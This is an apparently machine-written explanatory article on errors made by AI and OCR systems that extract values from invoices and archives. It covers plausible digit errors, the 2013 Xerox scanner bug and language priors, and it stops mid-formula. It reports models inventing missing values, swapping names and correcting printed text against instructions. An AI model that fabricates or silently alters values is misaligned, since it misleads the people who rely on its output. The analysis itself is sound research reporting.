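# Plausible errors in AI document extraction: why they are hard to detect, and what production trust can rest on

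## How values are extracted from documents, and the ways they go wrong

Document extraction means reading a document and returning named values from it, such as the total on an invoice or the date on a contract. Clerks used to do this by hand, keying figures from paper into an accounting or records system. Software has taken over much of the work, and AI models that take an image of the page as input do a growing share of it. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 550 billion invoices a year. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), which presents a test set of 10,000 real receipts and invoices, lists finance, logistics and law as the main areas of use. Banks use extraction to pay suppliers and take on new clients, clinics use it to collect scores from handwritten assessment forms, and archives use it to make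 old typewritten files searchable.

A field is a named slot, such as "invoice date", together with the value that the system returns for it. A schema is a list of fields, usually with a type and a one-line description for each. The ground truth for a field is the value on the page, established independently of the system under test. If the page has no value for a field, the correct answer is an explicit blank, which programmers write as null. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends storing the text as printed ("1.250,00 EUR") separately from its normalised form (the number 1250.00 and a currency code), so that reading errors can be told apart from conversion errors.

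In an invented one-page invoice dated 3 June 2026, the seller, Calder Paper, bills the buyer, Tern Street Clinic, a net amount of 1,240.00 plus 248.00 in tax, for a gross total of 1,488.00. The invoice has an account reference, 79444, but no due date. The extraction schema has eight fields: net, tax, gross, invoice date, due date, account reference, seller and buyer. The ground truth for the due date is null.

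### Two designs

The older design is a pipeline of three programs. The first looks for text on the page image and draws a box around each word or line. The second uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the picture inside each box into characters. The invoice is now a list of strings with coordinates, with "Net" at the left of a line and "1,240.00" at its right. The third program assigns these strings to fields. It may follow hand-written rules, such as taking the first number to the right of "Net" as the net amount, or it may be a language model that receives the OCR text and the schema.

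Each program works only from what the one before it produced. If the OCR step turns 1,240.00 into 1,290.00, the last step has no image to check and passes on the wrong amount. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) shows how much accuracy depends on the OCR step. With an off-the-shelf OCR model, 29 to 30% of fields in the archaeological records were correct, whether simple text patterns or a language model did the final assignment. Further training the OCR model on such records raised field accuracy to about 92%. Values can also be attached to the wrong label. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), which tested language models on OCR text, reports this error on forms, where flattening the page into a stream of text removes the spatial cues that tie a value to its label.

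The newer design replaces all three programs with a vision-language model, a language model that takes images as input and writes text about them. The system sends the model the page image and the schema in a single request. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC, 2026) includes a good example of a prompt. It lists 19 invoice fields with a short description of each, along with instructions to copy the text exactly as printed and leave out absent fields. It also includes a few rules on amounts, such as that gross equals net plus tax. The model then writes its answer from beginning to end, a fragment of a word at a time, as it writes any other text.

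A model that reads the page image directly produces no complete transcription, so there is no intermediate text to check. It usually doesn't return the value's location on the page either. But it has direct access to columns, ruled lines, tick boxes and handwriting. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on scanned cognitive and behavioural assessments. The model did far better with the page image than with text from the OCR engine Tesseract. Tesseract is old and struggles with handwriting, so the gap is probably smaller on clean printed invoices.

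Many current products combine a vision-language model with other software. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can open the file repeatedly, enlarge part of a page, run scripts and revise their answer. Commercial extraction services prepare the pages and handle the schema behind a single interface.

### Five kinds of error

In a misreading, the system reads characters on the page as different characters. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 vision-language models on about 6,000 documents. In one example from the paper, a model read a printed tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32.

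A system can also copy a value accurately from the document but put it in the wrong field. Ji and colleagues give the example of a net total returned as the gross amount. Jin and colleagues describe a payment advice where the billed customer was Katz Media Group, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned GMMB Inc, the company making the payment. On another document, the same model returned the issue date as a timestamp from the footer that showed when the page was printed.

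Invention means returning a value where the page has none. For example, the Calder Paper invoice has no due date, so returning 3 July 2026, thirty days after issue, would be an invention. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the characteristic failure on dense forms, where many boxes are blank. How a system asks for a value can greatly change how often the model invents one. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 social-media posts that showed a count of replies but no reply text, and asked about the public reaction. The model made something up in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 trials when a form required a sentiment value. Those inputs were short texts, so the figures do not carry over to scanned invoices, though required fields are just as common in invoice extraction.

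Omission is the reverse of invention: the page has a value but the system returns none, as when the invoice's tax line comes back blank. A different benchmark, also named *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), scores the two errors separately because an omission loses true information, while an invention can put false information into downstream systems.

The fifth kind, silent correction, occurs when a system corrects a mistake on the page instead of reproducing it. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran OCR engines and vision-language models on 175 microfilmed pages from the time of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The vision-language models corrected some of the typists' spelling mistakes and left others alone. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes", although it had been instructed to preserve the original spelling.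 The same could happen with an invoice total. If Calder Paper had added up wrongly and printed a gross total of 1,478.00 instead of 1,488.00, the ground truth would still be 1,478.00. A system that returned 1,488.00 would be in error, even though that is the correct sum, and the clinic would not know to query the invoice.

The mix of errors varies with the material. *Demystifying Funding* (2026) sorts the 60 errors that its best system made on the text of UK research-funding documents: 30 invented values, 17 correct values in the wrong field, 9 values that differed from the annotators' (mostly by rounding) and 4 omissions. Misreading hardly arises there because the text needs little deciphering. Omissions make up a larger share of the errors in documents of more than 50 pages, where Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues found that most systems lost whole records from long tables and misread comparatively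 little.

Now suppose that a system processes the Calder Paper invoice and gets four of the eight fields wrong:

| Field | On the page | Returned | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 1,240.00 | 1,290.00 | Misreading |
| Invoice date | 3 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Misreading |
| Account reference | 79444 | 79144 | Misreading |
| Seller | Calder Paper | Tern Street Clinic | Right value, wrong field |

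All four errors are plausible rather than visible. A plausible error is a wrong value that could have been correct on a similar invoice, while a visible error, such as a letter inside an amount, can be recognized from its form alone.

### Character error rate

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate. An evaluator lines up the system's transcription with the true text and counts the fewest single-character edits that turn one into the other. With S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions, and N characters in the true text, the rate is

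CER = (S + D + I) / N.

If the invoice has 1,000 characters, one wrong digit in the net amount gives a character error rate of 0.1%, and the three misread digits in the table together give 0.3%. The wrong seller doesn't add to the rate, because a transcription can contain both company names correctly and the mistake arises only when the system assigns them to fields. So half the extracted fields can be wrong even when 99.7% of the characters are transcribed correctly.

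Current character error rates are in this range. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) reports 0.13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or roughly one wrong character in 770, and 1.39% for Mistral OCR v3, or roughly one in 72. Even at the lower rate, a page the size of the invoice could contain one wrong digit. The rate also weighs every character equally. In Lonkar's example, misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 raises the rate about as little as a slip in a paragraph of small print.

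Measurements on real documents support this. In *FinCriticalED*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark 9,481 facts (amounts, dates, currency units, names and financial terms) on 859 pages of financial documents. They then scored each system on how many words its output shared with the true text and on how many of the facts it preserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on both, with 98.84% word overlap and 97.23% of facts. Among the other systems, higher overlap did not always mean more facts preserved. Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.12 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick on overlap but 7.22 points lower on facts. MinerU2.5, a pipeline, reached 95.71% overlap but preserved only 54.05% of the currency units. A language model checked the facts, so small differences deserve little weight, but errors in its checking do not explain a gap of more than 40 points.

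Gardella and colleagues found the same problem in vision-language models, which mostly had lower character error rates than the traditional engines. The best model's median error rate per page was 1.72%, against 11.86% for Tesseract. But the models sometimes replaced one country with another, or a person's name with someone else's, where the print was perfectly legible. A swapped name adds only a few character errors, but it changes who the document is about.

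### How accurate current systems are

Most extraction benchmarks score fields directly. A common measure is F1, which for one document equals 2C / (M + G), where C is the number of correct values, M the number returned and G the number expected. Wrong, surplus and missing values all lower the score.

Many systems now score above 95% on most older benchmarks, according to *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The team works at LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service, and built a deliberately difficult replacement from 100 synthetic documents with charts, diagrams, in-house terminology and rules that change the meaning of a figure. Codex with GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and Claude Code with Opus 5.5 scored 93.1%, but Opus returned the most documents without any errors, 61 compared with Astra's 59. The team had kept documents that its pilot systems failed on, so systems should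 do better on ordinary paperwork.

Simpler set-ups are much less accurate on long documents. In the July *ExtractBench*, from the same company, Gemini 3.5 Flash in a single call scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over fifty. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 93.6% across all lengths, and LlamaIndex's own product came first with 95.6%.

Accuracy varies widely in other studies. Hsu and colleagues measured 97.5% field accuracy on a behavioural questionnaire and 88% on cognitive tests, where a page with a hand-drawn clock lowered the average. In Ji and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro, by now an older model, averaged about 82% and reached 87% on English invoices. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested several systems on synthetic bank cheques and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy collapsed on one field, the date. Jin and colleagues' two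 smaller models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, matched the reference value on only 52 to 64% of fields.

Part of that spread comes from the scoring. Jin and colleagues counted "Cumulus-Lake Charles KYKZ-FM" as wrong because the reference had the company name without the radio station's call sign, though many accounts departments would have accepted it. A field accuracy figure therefore means little without the matching rule, the model and the kind of document.

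Accuracy counted by field also looks better than the same performance counted by document. A system that got 97% of fields right, with errors falling independently, would return all eight fields of an invoice like Calder Paper's correctly 78% of the time (0.97 to the eighth power). Real errors tend to cluster, so more documents have no errors and the rest have more errors each. In one *ExtractBench Pro* filing, a system that overlooks a single note about which table replaces which gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong.

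## Plausible errors, and what the output alone can reveal

A wrong value is plausible if it could be the correct value of the same field on another invoice that a company might receive, and visible if not. The 1,290.00 returned for Calder Paper's net amount is plausible because many invoices have that net amount, while an invoice date of 31 June would be a visible error.

This definition limits what any check on the output can do. A clerk or program that sees only the field name and the returned value cannot tell whether the system read "Net: 1,290.00" correctly from one invoice or wrongly from another, so a rule that rejects the entry in one case must reject it in both. At best, the rule can stop unusual values, such as a stationery bill for 1,240,000.00, but it will also stop the occasional genuine one.

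Whether an extraction error is plausible depends on which documents are being processed. Tern Street Clinic is a plausible seller on invoices in general. But the clinic's own accounts department handles only bills from other companies, so it could reject the clinic's name in the seller field. That check depends on knowing which bills the department receives, because the name itself is not odd.

### Non-word and real-word errors

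Spelling correction has the same divide. Kukich's survey *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (1992) separates non-word errors, which produce a string that is in no dictionary ("teh"), from real-word errors, which produce a different valid word ("see you in five minuets"). The Unix program *spell*, one of her examples, looked up every string of a document in a list of 25,000 words and printed the ones it did not find. This method catches "teh" but misses "minuets" if that word is on the list, since only the rest of the sentence shows that it is a mistake.

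A larger dictionary misses a larger share of errors. Kukich cites estimates by Peterson that about 2% of single typing errors would go undetected with a small word list, 10% with 50,000 words and almost 16% with 350,000. But short lists raise false alarms on correct but rare words. When Damerau and Mays extended a list from 50,000 to 60,000 words, they eliminated 1,348 false alarms in a 22-million-word corpus and missed only 23 more errors.

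OCR errors used to be comparatively easy to catch. OCR engines confuse characters of similar shape, such as O and D or t and f, which often produces letter sequences that English does not use. Kukich cites Harmon's finding that 42% of all possible letter pairs never occur in ordinary English text, and that replacing one letter at random creates at least one such pair 70% of the time. She also reports an experiment in which Hanson and colleagues checked 7,662 six-letter words, each with one letter misread by a scanner, against a table of the three-letter combinations that occur at each position in a word. They caught 7,561 of the errors.

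Automatic correction can undo this advantage. A computational linguist at the University of Toronto points out that a word processor's autocorrect sometimes silently changes a non-word into the wrong real word. A reader would probably have noticed the original typo, but has much less reason to question its replacement.

### Why digits are the worst case

Dictionaries and letter tables work because most strings of letters are not words. Peterson calculated that only about half a percent of the possible single errors in a 350,000-word list turn one word into another. (The 16% above is so much higher because it weights words by how often people use them, and short, common words have the most neighbours.)

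Digits have almost no such protection. The net amount 1,240.00 has six digits, and each could be misread as any of nine others, giving 54 possible single-digit misreadings. All but 0,240.00 are ordinary amounts. The account reference 79444 has 45 possible single-digit misreadings, and unless the supplier's numbering follows some rule, any of them could be another customer's reference. Dates have a little more structure. If the invoice date is printed as 03/06/2026, there are 36 ways to misread one digit of the day or month, and 18 of them give another real date. A table of impossible pairs doesn't help either, since every pair from 00 to 99 turns up in amounts. The main exceptions are identifiers with built-in check digits, such as international bank account numbers.

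Hemmer, Brachat and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts*, put a number on the difficulty. They drew words from five collections of documents, corrupted some of the characters at random, and had an idealised corrector guess the original word. For a corrupted string o, the corrector chooses the word w with the highest value of

p(o | w) × p(w),

where p(o | w) is the probability that the corruption turns w into o, and p(w) is the frequency of w in the collection. Hemmer and colleagues supplied the true value of both, so no other method that looks at one word at a time could do better on average. The errors that remain come from the text itself, because several words could have produced the same string.

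With corruption modelled on real OCR output, the corrector still got 8.4% of words wrong on receipts and 7.1% on forms. It did better on legal documents, teaching texts and handwritten lines. Words containing digits make up about 25% of the receipts and 14% of the forms, but less than 2% of each of the other collections. Part of the gap is because the OCR output, which came from a 2019 competition, confused digits about twice as often as the average character. But words containing digits were also much harder to restore when every character was equally likely to change.

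The absolute rates are out of date, since current systems misread far fewer characters on clean print. The experiment also made numbers easier to correct than they are in practice, because the corrector had a list of all the amounts in the collection and could rule out any others. A real accounts department constantly receives amounts it has never seen before.

### The Xerox scanners

The best-known case of plausible digit errors did not involve AI. In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office scanner and copier, with text recognition (OCR) switched off. A small box in each room of the plan showed its floor area. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* reports that the copy showed about 22 square metres for one room and 14 for the next, although the second room was plainly much larger.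 Three of the printed numbers were wrong, even though they were crisp and neatly laid out.

A second example turned up in a cost table scanned some weeks earlier. A 65 had become an 85, which stood out because the figures in such tables usually ascend. After Kriesel published the scan, readers pointed out that a 60 in the same table had also become an 80. Kriesel had missed that error even while studying the table as an example of wrong numbers.

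The cause was how the machines compressed their scans into JBIG2, an image format designed for scanned text. A JBIG2 compressor can cut the page into small patches, group the patches that look alike, and save a single picture for each group along with a list of the places where it belongs. If the matching is too loose, a 6 ends up in a group of 8s, and the file shows a sharp 8 where the paper has a 6. In a lossless variant, the compressor also saves the difference between each patch and the shared picture, so that the scan can be reconstructed exactly. According to Kriesel, Xerox seems to have left out that step.

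Ordinary compression damage blurs a character, so the reader can see that something is wrong, but the false 8s here had the small dent on the left side that distinguishes an 8 from a 6 in that typeface. Kriesel printed a test page of digits in 7-point Arial, scanned it and found many sixes replaced by eights, with correct sixes all around them. On the construction plan, a WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while a WorkCentre 7556 made different ones on each of three runs. Comparing two scans of the plan would have revealed errors on the 7556 but not on the 7535.

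By then the bug was eight years old. By resellers' figures, it affected hundreds of thousands of machines, and Kriesel writes that nobody had discovered it before. Xerox's account changed several times within a week. Kriesel reported the problem on 25 July to support staff, who had never heard of it but managed to reproduce it. He went public about a week later. On 6 August Francis Tse, a principal engineer at Xerox, attributed the substitutions to low quality and resolution settings and recommended the "higher" quality level. Tse also quoted a warning from the machines' settings menu that the "normal" level could cause "character substitution errors". So Xerox had known about the risk at its strongest compression, and had documented it in the menu and the manuals.

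The next day Rick Dastin, head of Xerox's office products business, told customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that they "will not see a character substitution issue" at the factory settings. On 9 August Kriesel reproduced the errors at the factory compression level and a finer resolution than the factory minimum. Two days later Dastin conceded that, because of a software bug, neither the default nor the highest quality mode completely prevented substitution. In a question-and-answer sheet dated 13 August, Xerox (2013) called substitution "unlikely" with normal office documents, but possible with "stress documents" that had small fonts, stray pixels or several previous passes through a scanner. Kriesel objected that the replaced characters, even small ones, could be perfectly readable on the original.

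Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) dates the first software patches to 22 August and the last to 10 October. The patches stopped the machines from making new errors but could not repair eight years of existing files. If a file stores only the shared picture, nobody can recover from it what was printed on the paper. Xerox sold through many separate dealers and had no central list of customers, so Kriesel could not establish how many machines received the patch.

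In Germany the affair led to a rule against a compression technique. The rule does not mention archives, though people often describe it as a ban on JBIG2 for archives. The PDF Association reported in 2015 that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had prohibited pattern matching in scans with legal significance, without naming JBIG2, and that the rule had bound federal agencies since 16 March of that year. The version in BSI (2017) covers scans that replace paper originals, which the owner then destroys. It permits lossy compression in general but bans all "symbol coding", the reuse of one stored picture for several characters, because the BSI holds that even with a correct implementation, nobody can be certain that the scan matches the paper.

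In both of Kriesel's examples, people found the error by comparing the number with something else on the page, such as the drawn size of a room or the order of a column, and not by examining the digits themselves. An account reference has no such context to check it against, so a wrong one could have stayed in the files indefinitely.

### How much a look at the value is worth

The benefit of inspecting values by eye, or with a program that tests their form, depends mostly on how many of the wrong ones look fine. Let e be the share of all values that are wrong, p the share of wrong values that look fine, and c the share of correct values that look fine. By Bayes' rule, the share of wrong values among those that look fine is

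e × p / (e × p + (1 − e) × c).

The table uses invented numbers to compare a system whose errors are mostly plausible with one whose errors are mostly visible. In both, 2% of values are wrong and 99% of the correct ones look fine.

| Out of 10,000 values | 95% of wrong values look fine | 30% of wrong values look fine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but look fine | 190 | 60 |
| Wrong and look odd | 10 | 140 |
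| Correct and look fine | 9,702 | 9,702 |
| Correct but look odd | 98 | 98 |
| Share wrong among those that look fine | 1.9% | 0.6% |

In the left-hand column, a clerk who checks every odd-looking value checks 108 and finds 10 errors, which lowers the error rate of the remaining values only from 2% to 1.9%. In the right-hand column, the clerk checks 238 values and finds 140 errors, which cuts the error rate of the rest by more than two thirds. If wrong values looked fine as often as correct ones (p = c), the formula would reduce to e, and checking the odd-looking values would not lower the error rate of the rest.

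The same formula shows what a more accurate system gains if its remaining errors are harder to see. If 95% of its errors look fine, it needs an overall error rate of about 0.64%, about a third of the right-hand system's 2%, to match that system's result.

### Traditional OCR and vision-language models

Traditional OCR makes plausible digit errors too. An engine that misreads a smudged 6 as an 8 returns an amount as believable as a language model's, and for that value the two designs are equally bad. Any difference between them must be in p, the proportion of errors that look fine.

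Plausible errors probably make up a lower proportion of the errors from traditional engines. These engines recognise characters largely by shape and can output either letters or digits. Hemmer and colleagues note that a misread 1 most often comes out as an i, t or l and seldom as an 8. A letter in the middle of an amount is a visible error. A vision-language model is less likely to put one there, because it tends to output text that fits the context. The older engines lose this advantage if an operator restricts them to digits in amount fields, because a misread 1 can then only come out as another digit, which is a plausible error.

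Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, collected 61 million character errors that seven systems made in 16 languages. Where they could count real words, a general vision-language model's wrong letters formed one far more often than expected by chance, while a traditional pipeline's did so at close to the chance rate. Checking words against a list therefore misses more of the model's errors.

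Nguyen and Zang also had a language model rate how hard each error would be for a reader to notice and correct. Their examples include "strategicallv", which any reader can correct, and the agency acronym AGFD misread as ACFD, which changes the organisation with no visible sign of a mistake. Both count as one wrong character. When they compared outputs with equal numbers of errors, the vision-language model's errors were rated more serious than those of the traditional engine EasyOCR in Chinese and Vietnamese, but less serious in English, French and Spanish. For wrong letters alone, excluding spaces, punctuation and accents, the vision-language model's errors were rated more serious in every language they could compare except Spanish. These results don't carry over directly to digits, because nearly every digit string would count as a word, so the real-word test has no equivalent for them.

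The Uruguayan archive study by Gardella and colleagues shows the same trade-off on difficult scans. Its 175 microfilmed pages come from a collection of more than three million, mostly typewritten reports by government agencies. The films are noisy and purely black and white, and investigators use the documents to identify victims and reconstruct what happened to them. The test covered 17 systems, four of them traditional. All ran on local computers for reasons of privacy, so the leading commercial models are missing. These are the character error rates of all four traditional engines and two of the vision-language models:

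| System | Type | Median per page | Mean per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language model for documents | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional OCR | 8.18% | 10.87% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |
| EasyOCR | Traditional OCR | 20.70% | 25.41% |

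On a typical page, Qwen made less than a third as many character errors as DocTR, the best of the traditional engines, but DocTR had a slightly better mean score. A few very bad pages can distort the mean, and the vision-language models had some. On those pages, they skipped large parts of the text or repeated the same fragment endlessly, often after a long row of dots. Such repetition is very easy to see, and it greatly worsens the score.

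By contrast, a sentence with a swapped name or country still reads naturally, and on a page of 2,000 characters, exchanging one six-letter surname for another adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the error rate. Most of these swaps occurred in clearly legible print. In lists of names, some models added people who were not on the page. Where the film had no recoverable text, most of the models that Gardella and colleagues compared wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model, even though the instructions included a marker for illegible passages.

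Gardella and colleagues distinguish such hallucinations, which have no basis in the image, from ordinary recognition errors, such as reading an e as a c because the film is damaged. These errors have different causes, but readers often can't tell them apart from the output alone. If a scratch makes a 3 look like an 8, the resulting date is as plausible as one that a model made up.

The study gives examples of the swapped names but no count, so it provides no rate of plausible errors for either kind of system. We therefore can't tell which kind would put fewer unnoticed errors into an archive. Qwen's advantage over DocTR on a typical page is slightly more than three to one, and in the invented calculation above, raising the share of errors that are plausible from 30% to 95% would cancel nearly all of it.

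## Why models write a likely value when the page is unclear

A reader who can't make out a digit relies on the marks on the page and on what such documents usually contain. A clerk who sees "202" and a smudge on a new invoice will assume the current year, and will nearly always be right. Vision-language models fill gaps in a similar way. Many of their guesses are also correct, but the wrong ones look just as ordinary because they are likely values too.

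### Combining the pixels with the prior

Researchers call a model's expectation of which text is likely, before it takes the page into account, its language prior. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reader would combine the prior with the image:

p(text | image) ∝ p(image | text) × p(text).

The first factor on the right is the probability of the image if the page had that text, and the second is the prior. Hemmer and colleagues' idealised corrector used the same rule, with a corrupted string in place of the image.

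Suppose Calder Paper's net amount is 1,240.00, but the tens digit is blurred and could be either a 4 or a 9. Suppose also that 1,290.00 is three times as common as 1,240.00 in the model's training documents, because prices ending in 90 are popular. The blur looks slightly more like a 4, in that a printed 4 would produce it 1.5 times as often as a printed 9. The odds are then 3 to 1.5, or 2 to 1, in favour of 1,290.00, so even an ideal reader with this prior would return the wrong amount.

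| State of the digit | Odds from the pixels, 4 against 9 | Probability of 1,240.00 | Probability of 1,290.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 to 1 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Blurred | 1.5 to 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Erased | 1 to 1 | 25% | 75% |

The prior outweighs the pixel evidence only when that evidence favours the 4 by less than 3 to 1, so it makes almost no difference on clean print. Other text on the page can also change the result. A reader that used the tax and the gross total would choose 1,240.00, because 1,240 plus 248 is 1,488.

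A vision-language model need not follow this rule exactly. It learns from examples to predict the next fragment of text from the image and the text so far, without calculating the two factors separately. It may therefore give either one the wrong weight, especially on kinds of image that were rare in its training. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that damaged documents are such a case, because developers mostly train on clean ones. Even a model that weighs both factors correctly writes only one value. At odds of 2 to 1, it outputs 1,290.00 with no sign that 1,240.00 was a serious alternative.

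A page that is clear to a person can also be unclear to the model, because many services shrink large images before the model receives them. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, report that a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is reduced to 2,212 by 1,659 before current Claude models receive it. They printed random five-character codes at ten sizes on blank images and found the size at which each model read half of the codes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 4.2 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide, but 12 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide.

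Ordinary scans have some margin in text size. At 300 dots per inch, a capital letter in 7-point Arial is about 21 pixels tall. On images 4,096 pixels wide, none of the seven models needed more than 9 pixels at default settings. The margin is smaller for a phone photo of several receipts or a large drawing with small labels.

### Tests with nonsense text

Researchers can measure how much a model relies on its prior by having it transcribe clearly printed text that makes no sense. A system that reads letter by letter should copy this text about as well as ordinary prose.

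Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, did this with DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page image into a few "vision tokens" (as few as 64) and has a language model turn them back into text. They rendered the text of 112 English pages as clean images. In one altered version they replaced key words with absurd ones, so that "published in other issues of the Speaker" became "breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker". In others they swapped or shuffled letters within some words. The last version contained only random strings of 2 to 10 letters. The table gives the average precision, the share of the output that was correct, in three compression modes. Tiny compresses the page most and Base least.

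| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Key words replaced by absurd ones | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random strings | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

Many of the errors were repairs. The model turned "ayreadl" into "already", "Squeaker" into "Square", and "eepetadr" (a scrambled "repeated") into "expected". The last is a plausible error because "expected" fits the sentence but was neither on the page nor in the original text.

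The study's headline result, a drop from about 90% to 20%, applies only to Tiny mode. Base mode lost 36 points on random strings and less than one point on absurd words. The larger drop in Tiny mode is what Bayes' rule would predict, since a heavily compressed image contains less information about each letter and the output therefore depends more on the prior. Few people would choose Tiny mode for invoices, so the Base figures are more relevant.

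Liang and colleagues also compared ordinary text with random strings on other systems. On the random strings, accuracy fell by 60 points for HunyuanOCR, 59 for Nougat and 51 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. They describe the falls among such end-to-end models as 40 to 60 points, but the two versions of MonkeyOCR lost only 25 and 17. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, fell by only 4.9 points, from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the random strings were legible and poor images did not cause the larger falls. But the comparison between the two designs depends on PaddleOCR-v5 alone, because the only other pipeline tested, MinerU, treated each page as a single block of text and got under 10% right even on ordinary text.

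Worse performance on random strings doesn't prove that the prior overruled clear pixels each time. Ordinary words also help a reader in harmless ways, such as by showing whether a vertical stroke is an l or a capital I, and random strings remove that help too. The test used dense prose, and Liang and colleagues leave open whether tables and other material with little context would give the same result. An account reference is more like a random string than like a sentence, but it uses only ten symbols, so the 61.7% is a poor guide to how often a model would misread one.

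### Greek and Arabic print

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on printed editions in two other scripts, Ancient Greek and Arabic, with five open vision-language models and two traditional engines, Tesseract and Kraken. On real scans, neither kind of system was consistently more accurate. Kraken, which was trained on similar books, had the lowest character error rate in Arabic and tied for the lowest in Greek, but Tesseract did worse than most of the vision-language models.

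The difference appeared when they scrambled the text before rendering it as page images. Changing the order of the words hardly mattered, with median increases in the character error rate of at most 1.65 percentage points. Scrambling the letters mattered much more:

| Median increase in character error rate | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision-language models | 12.6 to 42.5 points | 10.6 to 26.2 points |
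| Tesseract and Kraken | 2.8 to 6.1 points | 2.5 to 5.7 points |

In both languages, every vision-language model lost more accuracy than any traditional engine. The models' priors here seem to concern spelling and vocabulary more than sentence structure. The traditional engines lost some accuracy too, probably because they also learn which letters tend to follow each other.

Errors on the real scans show the same tendency. When the vision-language models misread the letters of a word, they produced another real word 27% of the time in Greek and 45% in Arabic. The figures were 17% and 22% for Kraken, and 21% and 34% for Tesseract.

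It would be natural to conclude that the models stop using the image and write what they expect. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this on three of them with a measure called image gain. For each fragment of text t that the model wrote,

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt).

The second term comes from running the model again without the image. A gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write that fragment without seeing the page. The paper then compares whole-word substitutions with small visual confusions, such as a wrong accent.

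In Greek, the results differed by model. The median gain for olmOCR-2-7B's whole-word substitutions was 0.17, so the image made the wrong text only about 1.2 times as likely. This fits the idea that the model was relying mostly on its prior. For Qwen3-VL-8B the median was 1.97, or about 7 times as likely, and its whole-word errors depended on the image more than its small confusions did, so it was using the page but misreading it. A smaller Qwen model showed no significant difference between the two kinds of error. In Arabic, whole-word substitutions had a lower median gain than small confusions in all three models.

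So two models can both replace a printed word with another real word, but for different reasons. Attempts to fix these errors also suggest that they have more than one cause. One method, M3ID, weakens the prior by subtracting the predictions a model makes without the image from those it makes with it. If relying too much on the prior were the whole problem, this should help everywhere. M3ID lowered the two Qwen models' median error rates by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek, but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic.

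### Why models guess instead of leaving a blank

The prior explains which value a model writes when the page is unclear, but not why it writes one at all. When the digit is erased, the model could leave the net amount blank, but both the request and the model's training often push it to write a value.

The request is the simpler cause. Many extraction services force the output to fit the schema, so if the schema requires a number, the model cannot return null. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of structured output from images, includes instructions for what to return when the model cannot extract a required field. If the schema has a list of permitted values, the model should return the first one, unless the schema specifies a default. For free text, it should return a row of # signs or, if the required pattern forbids them, other characters that fit. A row of # signs is easy to spot, but the first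 item on a list of currencies looks like a real answer. The invented sentiment values in Usman's experiment came from a required field of this kind.

Other designs allow blanks. The extraction prompts in the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) instruct the model to use empty strings for missing values. But "missing" normally means that the value is not on the page, whereas a blurred net amount is on the page but unreadable. Few schemas distinguish absent values from illegible ones. Without a separate code for illegible values, a blank field implies that the invoice has no net amount, which is also false.

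Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because training and testing reward it. They asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They compare such models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and a blank scores 0, so guessing is never worse, however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests will tend to end up with models that guess.

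Their proposed remedy is to penalise mistakes and state the penalty in the question. With a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering pays only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

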